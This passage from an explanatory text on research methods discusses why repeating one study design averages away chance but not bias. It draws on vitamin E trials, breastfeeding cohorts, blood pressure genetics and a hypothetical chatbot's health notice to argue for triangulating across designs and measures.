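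The trials did not confirm the benefit. In the Heart Outcomes Prevention Evaluation (HOPE), reported in *Vitamin E Supplementation and Cardiovascular Events in High-Risk Patients*, investigators randomly assigned 9,541 patients to 400 units of vitamin E a day or a placebo. After an average of 4.5 years, 16.2% of the vitamin group and 15.5% of the placebo group had had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, a relative risk of 1.05 (0.95 to 1.16). *Randomized trials of vitamin E* pools seven large trials and finds an odds ratio of 0.98 (0.94 to 1.03), where 1 means no effect. That interval is far from the one from the two cohorts.

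The most likely explanation is that people who take a lot of vitamin E differ from people who don't in ways the cohort investigators could not fully adjust for. The University of Bristol's *Vitamins not associated with reduced heart disease* (2004) describes a study of 4,000 British women in their sixties. Those who grew up in a house without a bathroom or running hot water had different blood levels of antioxidant vitamins decades later. Smoking, exercise and obesity also predicted these levels. *Those confounded vitamins*, by Lawlor, Davey Smith and colleagues (2004), cites a study in which the people worst off on every social and behavioural measure had four times the cardiovascular death rate of the people best off.

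A simplified calculation shows how this could produce the men's result. Suppose everyone is either advantaged or disadvantaged, and the disadvantaged have four times the risk. If 80% of vitamin takers and 50% of other people are advantaged, the takers' average risk is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 units and everyone else's is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 units. The takers' risk is then 0.64 times everyone else's, even though the vitamin does nothing. In a real study, adjusting for smoking and other known risk factors would remove part of that gap, so the imbalance would have to be larger or involve more factors to produce the same ratio. Nurses and male health professionals probably had much the same imbalance, so studying the men after the women could not reveal it.

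Defenders of vitamin E could reply that the trials had a different target effect from the cohort studies. The HOPE patients already had cardiovascular disease or diabetes, while the cohorts began with healthy people. But *Vitamins E and C in the prevention of cardiovascular disease in men* (2008) reported a long trial among men at initially low risk, and it also found no reduction in major cardiovascular events. Defenders could also object that HOPE's 4.5 years was too short. *Effects of long-term vitamin E supplementation on cardiovascular events and cancer* reported an extension of HOPE to a median of seven years, in which the relative risk of major cardiovascular events was 1.04 (0.96 to 1.14).

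The American College of Cardiology's *The Heart Outcomes Prevention Evaluation Study* (2010) adds that a trial of supplements does not test foods rich in vitamin E. That is correct, but it is no defense of the nurses' result, because supplements accounted for the association in that cohort. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force again recommended against taking vitamin E supplements to prevent cardiovascular disease.

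### Which errors repetition averages away

The vitamin E cohorts agreed because they had the same error. To see which errors behave like this, it helps to add a term for the site to the earlier formula for an estimate:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{true effect} + \text{site difference} + \text{design bias} + \text{chance error}$$

The true effect here is the average effect across all the places and populations in question. The site difference is how far the effect in one of them departs from that average. For example, a health warning may have a larger effect in a country with few pharmacists. Design bias and chance error correspond to the bias and random error in the earlier formula.

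Repeating a study at the same site changes only the chance error, while repeating it at another site also changes any difference due to the site. Averaging several studies shrinks the errors that vary independently from one study to the next, but it doesn't reduce a design bias that is the same in all of them.

Suppose the researchers measure effects in standard deviations of the outcome. They don't know the bias of any particular study, but they expect the biases of different designs to be scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10, which can be called the bias spread. (This is within the range that Zurovac and colleagues measured in education.) Each study has a standard error of 0.05, and for now the effect is the same at every site. Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so the typical error of a single study is $\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.05^2} = 0.112$. After three repetitions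 of one design, the typical error of the average is

$$\sqrt{0.10^2 + \frac{0.05^2}{3}} = 0.104$$

With three designs whose biases are independent, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2 + 0.05^2}{3}} = 0.065$$

Two more repetitions reduce the typical error by 7%, while two more designs reduce it by 42%. Even a hundred repetitions would leave an error of 0.10. The researchers may not notice how large the error is, because a meta-analyst who pooled the three repetitions would report a standard error of 0.05/√3 = 0.029, less than a third of the typical error.

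Differences between sites complicate the choice a little. The table gives the typical error of the average when the effect is the same at every site and when it varies with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Studies | Same effect everywhere | Effect varies by site |
|---|---|---|
| One study | 0.112 | 0.122 |
| Three repetitions, one site | 0.104 | 0.115 |
| Three repetitions, three sites | 0.104 | 0.108 |
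| Three designs, one site | 0.065 | 0.082 |
| Three designs, three sites | 0.065 | 0.071 |

Using three designs at three sites is best if the researchers can afford it. If they have one study and can pay for only one more, repeating the design at a new site halves the squared site spread and leaves the squared bias spread unchanged. Using a new design at the old site halves the squared bias spread and leaves the squared site spread unchanged. So a second design is better whenever the bias spread is larger than the site spread, if the two designs are about equally good.

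That condition can fail. The job-training programme discussed earlier seemed to help women a lot and young participants hardly at all, so anyone with a sound estimate for one group would have learned more from studying another group than from adding a second design. *Large-Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research*, by McShane, Tackett and colleagues, discusses this kind of variation between studies of the same effect.

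The calculation also assumes that the designs' biases are unrelated and as likely to be positive as negative. If the correlation between each pair of the three biases is 0.5, the typical error rises from 0.065 to 0.087. If the correlation is 1, the typical error is 0.104, the same as if the researchers had repeated one design. If all the designs tend to exaggerate the effect, the average will too, so designs that tend to err in opposite directions are more useful.

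### The same comparison in probabilities

People often want to know whether an effect exists at all. A second calculation treats each study as either positive or negative and gives the probability that the claim is true after several positive results.

Suppose the claim starts with a 50% probability of being true. A sound design gives a positive result 80% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. Each design has a 30% chance of being biased, and a biased design gives a positive result 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true. If the claim is true, the probability of three positives is 0.8³ = 0.512, whether the researchers use one design at three sites or three different designs. Their choice affects only the probability that a false claim gets three positives.

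If the researchers use one design three times, the design is either sound all three times or biased all three times. For a false claim, the probability of three positives is then

$$0.7 \times 0.05^3 + 0.3 \times 0.8^3 = 0.154$$

and the probability that the claim is true, given three positives, is 0.512/(0.512 + 0.154), or 77%. (The 50% starting probability cancels out.)

If they use three independent designs, each one has its own chance of being biased:

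$$(0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.8)^3 = 0.275^3 = 0.021$$

The claim's probability is now 0.512/(0.512 + 0.021), or 96%. A false claim can still produce three positive results, but usually only through three separate biases or some luck.

One positive result raises the probability that the claim is true to 74%. A second positive raises it to 77% if it comes from the same design, and to 89% if it comes from a new one. Even a thousand positives from the same design would leave the probability at 77%, because they would rule out luck but leave the 30% chance of bias as the only rival explanation.

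Researchers can seldom be sure that their designs are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all three designs share a bias, perhaps because they all rely on the same misleading survey question. For a false claim, the probability of three positives rises to 0.9 × 0.021 + 0.1 × 0.512 = 0.070, and the claim's probability falls from 96% to 88%. Most of the remaining doubt is about the shared bias, so adding more designs with the same problem could not raise the probability above 91%, no matter how many came out positive.

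A new design is also more informative when its result is negative. If the first study was positive and a rerun is negative, the claim falls from 74% to 66%. If the negative result comes from a new design, it falls to 45%. A false claim can easily produce a positive from a biased design and then a negative from a sound one, but a single design can't be both biased and sound. (The calculation assumes that the new design had a good chance of detecting a real effect. A negative result from a tiny study would mean much less.)

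These inputs are assumptions, and other values would give other percentages. The order of the results is less sensitive to the inputs because it depends mainly on bias carrying over from one use of a design to the next. Contrary to the common view, Rosenbaum (2001) argues in *Replicating effects and biases* that a poorly designed study tends to replicate even when its conclusion is wrong, because the same hidden bias can recur in a whole series of studies. A well-designed study is less likely to replicate when it is wrong. In the calculation above, a sound design that has given one false positive has a 5% chance of giving another, compared with 80% for a biased design.

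### When a second trial is the better choice

A new design can lose its advantage if it is much worse than the old one. Suppose researchers have run a randomised trial with a bias spread of 0.03 and a standard error of 0.05, giving a typical error of 0.058. They can repeat the trial or do a controlled observational study with the same standard error and a bias spread of 0.15.

A second trial reduces the typical error to $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.05^2/2} = 0.046$. With the observational study, the best they can do is to weight each result by the inverse of its expected squared error, which gives the trial 88% of the weight:

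$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{0.03^2 + 0.05^2} + \dfrac{1}{0.15^2 + 0.05^2}}} = 0.055$$

The second trial is better because most of the first trial's error was chance, which repetition reduces well. Enlarging the observational study would hardly help, because even eliminating its chance error would only bring the figure to 0.054. At the original sample size, the observational study would need a bias spread below about 0.06 to beat the second trial, and few such studies are likely to achieve that.

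Adding the weaker study can also make the estimate worse. To choose the 88% weight, researchers must know roughly how biased each design is. If they weight the two results equally, the typical error is 0.084, which is larger than if they had ignored the observational study. Gordon and colleagues' results on Facebook advertising suggest that researchers could easily make this mistake with a large and detailed dataset.

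Bias makes up more of a trial's error as its sample grows. If the first trial has a standard error of 0.01, its typical error is 0.032, and adding a second trial reduces that only to 0.031. Adding a natural experiment of the same size with a bias spread of 0.05 would reduce it to 0.027, even though the natural experiment is the more biased design. So a small trial probably needs repeating, while a very large one needs checking with a different design, if a reasonably good one exists.

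### What repetition is for

The vitamin E research also shows when repeating a design is useful. The Cambridge Heart Antioxidant Study, reported in *Randomised controlled trial of vitamin E in patients with coronary disease*, randomly assigned 2,002 patients and found that the vitamin nearly halved their risk of a cardiovascular death or non-fatal heart attack (relative risk 0.53, 0.34 to 0.83). This agreed with the cohorts and came from a different design, but it rested on only 105 events, 41 in the vitamin group and 64 in the placebo group. The HOPE trial used a similar design and counted 1,511 events without finding a benefit. The Cambridge patients may have differed in some way that mattered, but chance is the more likely explanation. Someone who had stopped in 1996 because a trial and two cohorts agreed would have drawn the wrong conclusion, which only more trials could correct.

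Luck is a bigger problem when researchers or journals select what to publish. If twenty teams test a useless treatment, one of them will probably get a significant result, and that may be the only one published. *Replicability* (2025) describes a project in which 223 scientists helped to repeat 100 findings from leading psychology journals. Of the 97 effects that were statistically significant the first time, 35 were significant in the same direction the second time. A rerun with a bigger sample is a good remedy for this problem. It is usually quicker than devising a new design, and if the effect vanishes, there may be no association left for a second design to explain.

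The blog post *Replication controversies* (2014) argues that if a method turns out to be so noisy that its results don't recur, the original study was never strong evidence for the phenomenon. The post was replying to Schnall, a psychologist, who had written that a direct replication can show whether a method is reliable but reveals little about whether the phenomenon exists. The post's argument seems right. A failed replication can remove the reason for believing a causal claim, but a successful one still leaves the claim exposed to every bias in the method.

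The post also defends repeating effects that nobody doubts, as a check on the replicators. One example is the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells another colour. If a laboratory can't reproduce the Stroop effect, its failure to reproduce another effect is only weak evidence against that effect.

Repetition can also catch mistakes, such as a reversed code in a spreadsheet or a faulty scale, but only if the second team redoes the step where the mistake occurred. A team that reuses the original analysis script will reproduce any error in it. *Replication*, a textbook chapter, points out that people are more motivated to double-check a result that contradicts what they already believe. Agreeing to a rerun before anyone knows the result avoids some of this bias.

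To check for fraud, other people need to rerun the study. If someone at the chatbot company had invented survey answers to make the notice look good, reanalyzing the same file would show nothing wrong. A second team that used the same design but recruited its own users and ran its own survey would get honest data. An independent team using a new design would too, but if its result disagreed with the original, nobody could tell whether the cause was fraud or the difference in design.

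The other reason to repeat a study is to find out how general an effect is. That is why researchers tested vitamin E in low-risk men after testing it in high-risk patients. Both studies were randomised trials, so any difference in their results would have been easier to attribute to the participants than if the design had changed too.

### When a new site changes the bias

The argument so far has assumed that a design has the same bias everywhere, which is a simplification. Confounding depends on who gets the intervention, and this can vary a lot between countries. To replicate effects without replicating biases, Rosenbaum advises varying the assignment mechanism, so that people go untreated for different reasons in the new study. A researcher can do this with a new design, but sometimes a carefully chosen site is enough.

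Brion, Lawlor and colleagues (2011) used this approach in *What are the causal effects of breastfeeding on IQ*. In Britain, breastfed children tend to have lower blood pressure, lower body mass index (BMI) and higher IQ, but their mothers also tend to be richer and better educated. In a cohort of about 5,000 children from south-west England, the odds of still breastfeeding at three months were about 13 times as high for the most educated mothers as for the least educated. In Pelotas, a city in southern Brazil, the corresponding ratio was 1.5, and even that could be due to chance. Both studies had the same basic design and made the same adjustments for income, parental education and social class. But most of the confounding suspected in Britain could not occur in Pelotas, because breastfeeding there had little to do with social position.

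The association should appear in both places if breastfeeding itself causes the outcome, but only in Britain if social advantage explains it. Brion and colleagues then compared both cohorts with PROBIT, a trial in Belarus that randomly assigned a programme promoting breastfeeding. The cohort figures in the table are differences for each step up in breastfeeding duration (under one month, one to three, three to six, and six or more). The trial figures are differences between the promotion and control groups, so only their direction can be compared with the cohort figures.

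| Outcome | Britain | Pelotas | Belarus trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | −0.35 (−0.55 to −0.14) | −0.13 (−0.83 to 0.57) | 0.2 (−2.9 to 3.3) |
| BMI (kg/m²) | −0.16 (−0.22 to −0.09) | 0.14 (−0.07 to 0.36) | 0.1 (−0.2 to 0.3) |
| IQ (points) | 0.97 (0.62 to 1.32) | 1.97 (0.88 to 3.05) | 5.9 (−1.0 to 12.8) |

In Pelotas, only the association with IQ remained; the one with BMI disappeared. The adjusted results also suggest an effect on IQ. In Britain, children breastfed for at least six months scored 8.4 points higher than those breastfed for less than a month, but only 2.9 points higher after adjustment for social position. In Pelotas, adjustment reduced the gap only from 6.7 points to 5.7, so there was much less confounding to remove. Brion and colleagues conclude that breastfeeding probably raises IQ but doesn't lower BMI or blood pressure.

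The evidence for blood pressure is weaker than that summary suggests. The Pelotas analysis included only about 1,000 children, and its confidence interval easily includes the British estimate. Brion and colleagues therefore added a pooled analysis of five cohorts in low- and middle-income countries, with more than 10,000 children. In that analysis, the blood pressure difference was 0.12 mmHg in the opposite direction, and the contrast with Britain was too large to attribute to chance.

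The trial is also less decisive than it looks. Promoting breastfeeding changes what only some mothers do, so the difference between the trial's groups would understate any effect of breastfeeding itself. The trial's confidence interval for IQ includes zero, although Brion and colleagues treat the result as confirmation. *Association between breastfeeding and intelligence, educational attainment, and income*, a later paper on children from Pelotas, gives a difference of 7.5 points for the same trial, which appears to be the figure for verbal IQ alone.

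A comparison like this also assumes that the true effect is about the same in both countries. Gutierrez and colleagues say that researchers have to judge this case by case when the estimates differ. For example, British formula milk may have raised children's BMI while the Brazilian substitutes did not. Brion and colleagues answer that such a difference would have to change the associations with BMI and blood pressure but not the one with IQ, which is possible but seems unlikely.

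Later evidence has complicated the BMI result. *Effect and Concern of Breastfeeding in Infants* cites a meta-analysis in which longer breastfeeding was associated with 26% lower odds of overweight or obesity, and the association was consistent across countries' income levels. That consistency supports a causal effect only if breastfeeding was unrelated to social advantage in the poorer countries in the analysis, as it was in Pelotas, and a country's income level does not show whether it was. Lawlor and colleagues, in their 2017 paper on triangulation, advise researchers to use measured confounders to check that the populations differ, as Brion and colleagues did.

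For IQ, the main remaining worry is the mother's intelligence, which social position captures only partly. When Horta et al. (2015) pooled the studies that had adjusted for maternal intelligence, breastfed children still scored 2.6 points higher (1.3 to 4.0), a smaller benefit than in the other studies. A study in the Philippines, which Brion and colleagues cite, helps because breastfeeding was more common there among poorer families. If social advantage explained the link, breastfed children there should have scored lower, but they scored higher.

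Rosenbaum also recommends varying the "treatment envelope", the supposedly irrelevant features that accompany a treatment. Breastfed babies normally have a mother who chose to breastfeed and hours of close contact with her, as well as the milk. A British trial mentioned in the Pelotas paper randomly assigned preterm babies to breast milk or formula, and mean IQ was higher in the breast-milk group. Random assignment removed the influence of the mother's choice, and presumably much of the difference in contact, so the trial supports a role for the milk itself. It doesn't settle how large the effect is for most children, because preterm babies may respond to milk differently from babies born at term.

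## Using related measures to ask one question

Adding a new design helps because its bias is unrelated to the old design's, but using the same questionnaire in both can give them a shared bias. Suppose the chatbot company's notice has no effect, so 10% of users act on wrong medical advice whether or not they see it. In the four-week survey, all of those who didn't see the notice admit to this, but a fifth of those who saw it are too embarrassed to. The survey would then show 10% of users acting on wrong advice without the notice and 8% with it.

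The coin-flip experiment gives an effect of 2 points. The comparison of Denmark and Norway also gives 2 points, since reported harm drops in Denmark when the notice arrives and stays level in Norway. Even an observational study that adjusted perfectly for caution would give 2 points. None of these studies is confounded, but all three are wrong by the same amount.

García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026), in *Identification multiplicity across study designs*, point out that when several analyses have the same target effect, the difference between two of their results equals the difference between their biases, so any part the biases share cancels out. Comparing the company's three studies could therefore reveal a bias in one of them, but detecting a bias shared by all three would require a different measurement of harm.

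Ordinary forgetfulness can also bias the results, by making the effect look smaller than it is. If a fifth of the harmed users in both groups forget what happened, a true fall from 10% to 8% looks like a fall from 8% to 6.4%, and the estimated effect is 1.6 points instead of 2 in every design.

The natural remedy is to use *related measures*, different measurements meant to capture the same underlying outcome or exposure. The experimenters could keep the survey while the analysts of Denmark and Norway count the dosing errors that doctors recorded. Gutierrez and colleagues describe a similar choice in research on alcohol and dementia. In health records, people who see doctors about other conditions are more likely to get a dementia diagnosis. Surveys that test everyone at intervals avoid this problem, but they can miss people who develop dementia and die between two rounds. If both sources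 gave the same answer, neither fault would explain it well.

But measures can also differ too much. Suppose the analysts count calls to pharmacists. The notice tells users to ask a pharmacist, so an effective notice should increase calls while reducing harm. Or suppose they count hospital admissions, and the notice prevents many minor mistakes but none of the rare serious ones. The survey would show a benefit and the hospital data would show none, but both could be right because the two studies addressed different questions.

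### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske devised a way to check whether different measurements measure the same trait. They observed that any test score reflects both the trait being tested and the method of testing. Scores on a questionnaire about harm, for example, depend on harm but also on how readily people tick "yes". To separate the two influences, researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlate every measurement with every other.

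Suppose the company measures two things about each user, acting on wrong advice ("harm") and anxiety about health. It measures each in two ways, with a questionnaire and by having nurses read the user's chat logs. The correlations in this table are invented.

| | Harm, questionnaire | Anxiety, questionnaire | Harm, logs | Anxiety, logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, questionnaire | (0.85) | | | |
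| Anxiety, questionnaire | 0.60 | (0.88) | | |
| Harm, logs | 0.45 | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| Anxiety, logs | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.35 | (0.82) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlation of each measurement with a repeat of itself. Convergence means that different methods agree about the same trait. Here the correlations between methods are 0.45 for harm and 0.50 for anxiety. These correlations should be clearly above zero and large enough to justify further study.

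Discrimination means that a measurement doesn't agree equally well with measurements of something else. The 0.45 for harm should at least exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, which are 0.15 and 0.12. Campbell and Fiske admit that this requirement may seem too obvious to state, but they found that published tests often failed it. It should preferably also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The nurses' readings pass, since 0.45 is above 0.35, but the questionnaire fails, since its two scores correlate at 0.60. (With three or more traits, researchers can also check whether the same traits go together whichever method they use.)

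Convergence shows that the questionnaire and the logs have something in common, and discrimination shows whether it is specific to harm. A company with only the questionnaire might conclude from the 0.60 that anxious users come to harm much more often. The link almost disappears when anxiety and harm are measured by different methods, so most of it probably comes from the way people fill in questionnaires.

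In real data, two measures of the same trait can be almost unrelated. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren by Kelley and Krey, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In a 1957 study by Burwen and Campbell, 57 people's attitudes to their fathers and to their bosses correlated at 0.64 when measured by interview, which looks like evidence for a general attitude to authority. But the interview measure of attitude to the boss correlated at −0.10 with a trait-checklist measure of the same attitude, so the two methods were evidently not measuring the same thing.

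Psychologists still use the matrix, but they disagree about the statistics. Marsh and colleagues write in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the more elaborate models later researchers built on it often fail to produce a solution, and that researchers don't agree on how to specify them.

The matrix has a more basic limit for causal questions. Correlations depend on which people score higher than others, and an intervention can change the scores without changing that order much. In the example at the start of this section, the survey's answers correlate perfectly with actual harm among users without the notice, and at 0.88 among users with it. Most psychologists would consider that a very good measure, yet the entire estimated effect is false. Before trusting a measure in a causal study, a researcher also needs to know whether the intervention changes how people respond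 to the measure.

### Failed assumptions and different targets

When two studies with different measures disagree, one of them may be biased, or they may have estimated different effects. García Meixide and Ríos Insua separate these possibilities with a simple identity:

$$\psi_j - \theta = \underbrace{(\psi_j - \theta_j)}_{\text{failed assumptions}} + \underbrace{(\theta_j - \theta)}_{\text{different target}}$$

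Here $\theta$ is the effect the researchers want to know, $\psi_j$ is the result study $j$ would give with an unlimited sample, and $\theta_j$ is the effect that $\psi_j$ would equal if the study's identifying assumptions held. The site difference in the earlier formula is an example of the second term.

Suppose the company wants to know how much showing the notice beside every medical answer, to all users over four weeks, would change how often users act on wrong advice. Suppose the true effect is a reduction of 2 points. The table gives invented sizes for four other effects that a flawless experiment might estimate instead.

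| What differs | The effect estimated | Reduction in points | Target difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | On cases that needed a doctor | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Population | Among users who respond to an email about the notice | 3.0 | +1.0 |
| Dose | Of a notice beside only the first answer each day | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Duration | Over a year, when many users have stopped reading it | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Real studies usually have both kinds of error. If a study of users who respond to emails gives 3.5 points, 1 point of its excess over the four-week experiment's 2 points comes from the different target and 0.5 from bias, but the 3.5 alone isn't enough to separate them. The two errors can also cancel. A year-long observational study with 1 point of upward confounding would give 2 points and appear to confirm the experiment, even though it has a different target and its assumptions are false.

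García Meixide and Ríos Insua say that the two terms can't be observed separately. Researchers have to infer what they can about each from how the study was done. This can be abused, because almost any two studies differ in population or duration, and someone who dislikes a result can always point to the difference afterwards. Lawlor and colleagues mention hormone replacement therapy. The idea that its effect on heart disease depends on how close to menopause women take it appeared only after the trial results. It may still be right, but it was a hypothesis that needed testing in new studies.

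### Blood pressure and heart disease

Lawlor and colleagues discuss a case where a target difference seems to be the better explanation. It concerns how much having lower systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) reduces coronary heart disease. They re-examined a 2014 paper in which the cardiologist Brian Ference and his colleagues compared their own genetic study with published results from cohorts and from trials of blood pressure drugs.

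The genetic design, called Mendelian randomisation, uses gene variants that slightly raise or lower blood pressure as instruments. People inherit these variants more or less at random, so the variants are largely independent of their wealth and habits. Comparing heart disease among people with different variants gives the effect of lower blood pressure, provided the variants affect the heart only through blood pressure.

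| | Drug trials | Cohorts | Genetic study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 25 trials, 109,797 people | 61 cohorts, 958,074 adults | 22,223 cases, 64,762 controls |
| Coronary heart disease counted | Fatal and non-fatal | Fatal | Fatal and non-fatal |
| Mean length of exposure to lower pressure | 4.6 years | 13.2 years | 54.9 years |
| Main expected bias | Exaggerates the effect | Exaggerates the effect | Little or none |
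| Effect of 10 mmHg lower pressure | Smallest | Intermediate | Largest |

All three approaches indicate that lower pressure reduces heart disease, but by different amounts. Other analyses give rough estimates of these amounts. *Preventing the Progression of Prehypertension to Hypertension* cites a larger set of trials in which lowering systolic pressure by 10 mmHg or diastolic pressure by 5 mmHg reduced risk by 22% (95% confidence interval 17% to 27%), and cohorts in which the same difference in pressure was associated with a 25% (23% to 27%) lower risk. A later genetic study, *Association of Genetic Variants Related to Combined Exposure to Lower Low-Density Lipoproteins* (Ference, Bhatt and colleagues, 2019), gives 45% lower odds of a major coronary event when pressure is 10 mmHg lower.

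To see whether bias could explain the order of the results, Lawlor and colleagues asked which way each approach's main bias should push its result. The cohort investigators had probably not adjusted fully for body fat and height, which should make lower pressure look more beneficial than it is. Errors in measuring blood pressure would have weakened the association, but the investigators had corrected for that with repeat readings. The original trial figures were for lowering systolic pressure by 10 mmHg or diastolic pressure by 5 mmHg. The 2014 comparison attributed all of the benefit to the systolic reduction, which should also exaggerate its effect. For the genetic study, Lawlor and colleagues ran extra analyses to see whether the variants affected the heart other than through blood pressure, and found little sign of major bias.

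The genetic study gave the largest effect, but it should have given the smallest if these biases caused the differences. The observed order matches the length of exposure. The trials lowered blood pressure for a few years, the cohort investigators followed people for over a decade, and people carry their gene variants from conception. Lawlor and colleagues conclude that lower systolic pressure reduces heart disease, and that longer exposure reduces it more.

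The first half of that conclusion is more secure than the second. Three results can come in six possible orders, so it isn't very surprising that these fall in the same order as the lengths of exposure. With the larger set of trials, the trial and cohort estimates are also too close to rank with confidence, so the argument depends mostly on the genetic result. The figure of 13.2 years probably understates the cohorts' exposure, because people with high blood pressure when a cohort study begins have usually had it for some time. The effect also doesn't grow in proportion to the years of exposure. On the logarithmic scale that analysts use for such ratios, the genetic estimate is roughly 2.4 times the trial estimate, though the exposure is about twelve times as long.

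Timing is another possibility. Low pressure in youth might matter more than low pressure at 60. A genetic study covers a whole lifetime, so it can't easily distinguish that effect from the effect of longer exposure. García Meixide and Ríos Insua add that a lifelong genetic difference and a treatment begun at diagnosis can work through different pathways and affect different populations.

Evidence from within one population avoids some of these problems. *Long-term moderately elevated LDL-cholesterol and blood pressure* uses the Framingham Offspring Study, an American cohort, to estimate the risk of coronary heart disease over 16 years. The risk was 6.7% with a systolic pressure below 120 throughout and 8.4% with a pressure of 120 to 140 throughout. It was 8.6% with eight years below 120 followed by eight at 140 to 160, and also with twelve years below 120 followed by four at 160 or more.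 A shorter exposure to higher pressure carried about the same risk as a longer exposure to slightly raised pressure, and moving the years of higher pressure to the beginning made little difference. This supports the idea that both dose and duration matter, though the estimates still depend on adjusting for differences between people.

The most convincing evidence would be randomised trials in which the relative benefit grew with the length of treatment. *A meta-analysis of the long-term effects of antihypertensive therapy*, which covers 51 trials, describes such growth as a hypothesis prompted by the genetic studies and the long follow-up of some trials.

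The trials and the genetic study may both be right, but a person who starts taking tablets at 60 should expect something closer to the trial result. Ference and colleagues (2019) warn against assuming that their figures show the benefit of treatment. Higgins (2021) describes genetic studies as evidence on the potential effect of long-term interventions, which trials rarely evaluate.

Differences in the duration of exposure don't always explain why studies disagree. Lawlor and colleagues also compared studies of how a pregnant woman's blood glucose affects her baby's weight. For each extra 1 mmol/l of fasting glucose, the adjusted cohort estimates were about 115 grams, while a trial and a genetic study each gave estimates of more than 300 grams. If duration explained the difference, the trial should have given the smallest estimate, because it covered only about the last 11 weeks of pregnancy,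 while the cohorts covered the last 12 to 14 and the genetic study covered all of it.

Lawlor and colleagues had expected the trial estimate to be too large. They calculated it by dividing the difference in birthweight between the groups by the difference in glucose, but nobody had monitored the control group's glucose during the trial. They had to assume it stayed at its starting level, although glucose normally rises late in pregnancy, so they probably divided by too small a difference. Without the trial, longer exposure does go with a larger effect, but there is very little evidence left to support a pattern, and they ask for more, including repeated glucose measurements over more of the pregnancy.

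### Linking one measure to another

The simplest way to link related measures is to express them in a common unit. The blood pressure results were comparable only because each was given per 10 mmHg. *Use of Genetic Variants Related to Antihypertensive Drugs* also rescales each genetic estimate to the fall in pressure that the corresponding class of drug produced in trials. But a common unit can hide how far a result has been extrapolated. In the 2019 genetic study, people with above-median scores had a systolic pressure only 2.9 mmHg lower than the rest, so the figure for 10 mmHg is an extrapolation to more than three times that difference. It also matters whether effects are measured on a relative or an absolute scale. A fall in harm from 10% to 8% and a fall from 5% to 4% are both relative reductions of 20%, but the first is two percentage points and the second is one.

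Questionnaire results are often expressed in standard deviations, whose size depends on how much the respondents' scores vary. A 2-point improvement is 0.2 standard deviations in a group with a standard deviation of 10, but 0.4 in a group with a standard deviation of 5. Sometimes results can't be converted to a common unit. For breastfeeding and body mass index, some researchers compared children who were ever breastfed with those who never were, while others counted months of breastfeeding. Lawlor and colleagues therefore did not put these results on one graph and mainly compared their direction.

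Researchers can link the measures better, if they can afford it, by giving both to the same people. Gutierrez and colleagues recommend this for dementia, using a subsample with both health records and survey data. The chatbot company could have nurses interview 1,000 survey respondents from each group. If the interviews are accurate, the nurses will find about 100 harmed users in each group. All 100 in the group without the notice will have admitted the harm in the survey, but only 80 in the group with it. Dividing the survey's 8% by 0.8 gives 10%, the same rate as in the group without the notice, so the apparent benefit disappears.

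The company has to do this in both groups. If it interviewed only users without the notice, it would find that the survey was perfect and keep its false 2-point result. García Meixide and Ríos Insua state the general condition for combining a trial that records only a short-term measure with another dataset that links that measure to the long-term outcome. Among people with the same short-term result and background, the intervention must make no further difference to the expected long-term outcome, and the link must be the same in both datasets. The survey fails this condition because a "no" from a user who saw the notice is more likely to conceal harm than a "no" from one who didn't.

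The correction also adds random error. If the estimate that 80% of harmed users admit it comes from only 100 harmed users, it could easily be off by 8 percentage points, so the corrected rate of harm could be anywhere from about 9% to 11%. The company would need many more interviews to confirm a small effect.

Finally, researchers should decide which measures count as the same outcome before they see any results. Suppose the notice does nothing, and the company has five unrelated measures of harm, each with a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. If the company names one measure in advance, the chance that three independent studies all show a benefit is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If it can pick whichever measure came out well in each study, each study has a 23% chance of showing at least one benefit, and the chance that all three do is about 1 in 86. The three reports would then seem to agree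 that the notice reduces "harm", even if each used a different measure.

García Meixide and Ríos Insua advise stating the intervention, population, outcome, follow-up, effect scale, and the assumptions behind each analysis before presenting any estimates. A list of accepted measures should also include the direction each should move. A successful notice should increase calls to pharmacists, and the company needs to write that down before anyone counts the calls.

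## How results from different designs are put together

Once the researchers have written down the target effect and the measures they will accept, they can choose their designs. Lawlor and colleagues propose five minimum criteria for a valid triangulation:

1. The researchers compare results from at least two approaches, and ideally more, whose main sources of bias differ and are unrelated.
2. All the approaches address the same underlying causal question.
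3. The comparison takes account of how long the exposure lasted in each approach, and when it happened.
4. The researchers name the main sources of bias in each approach.
5. Where they can, they state which way each bias should push the result. Ideally, some of the approaches have biases that push in opposite directions.

The fifth criterion adds the most to ordinary good practice. If one design tends to exaggerate the effect and another to understate it, their biases push the results in opposite directions, so agreement between them is much harder to explain by error. The direction of each bias depends on the question as well as the design, so researchers can't look it up in a textbook.

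### Predictions before results

Treur and colleagues turn the criteria into a sequence of steps. Researchers state the causal question, draw a diagram of the assumed causes, find out what data exist, and choose methods with different biases. They then restate the question for each method, work out how each bias would affect the results, and write down what they would expect to find if the effect were real and if it were not.

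One example is the question of whether smoking during pregnancy causes depression in the child. One planned analysis relates the mother's smoking to the child's later symptoms, and another does the same with the father's smoking, which has no direct effect in the womb. The association should be clearly stronger for the mother's smoking if tobacco in the womb is the cause, but about equal for both parents if family circumstances are. A third analysis uses gene variants that make mothers more likely to smoke. If the children of mothers who carry the variants but didn't smoke in pregnancy also have more depression, the variants must be acting through something other than smoking in pregnancy.

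The predictions should allow for sample size. Treur and colleagues describe a study by van de Weijer and colleagues of whether more years of education improve wellbeing later in life. One of its four designs compared gene variants within families, which leaves little data. The team said in advance, when it would not sound like an excuse, that this result would probably not reach statistical significance and that they would look only at its direction.

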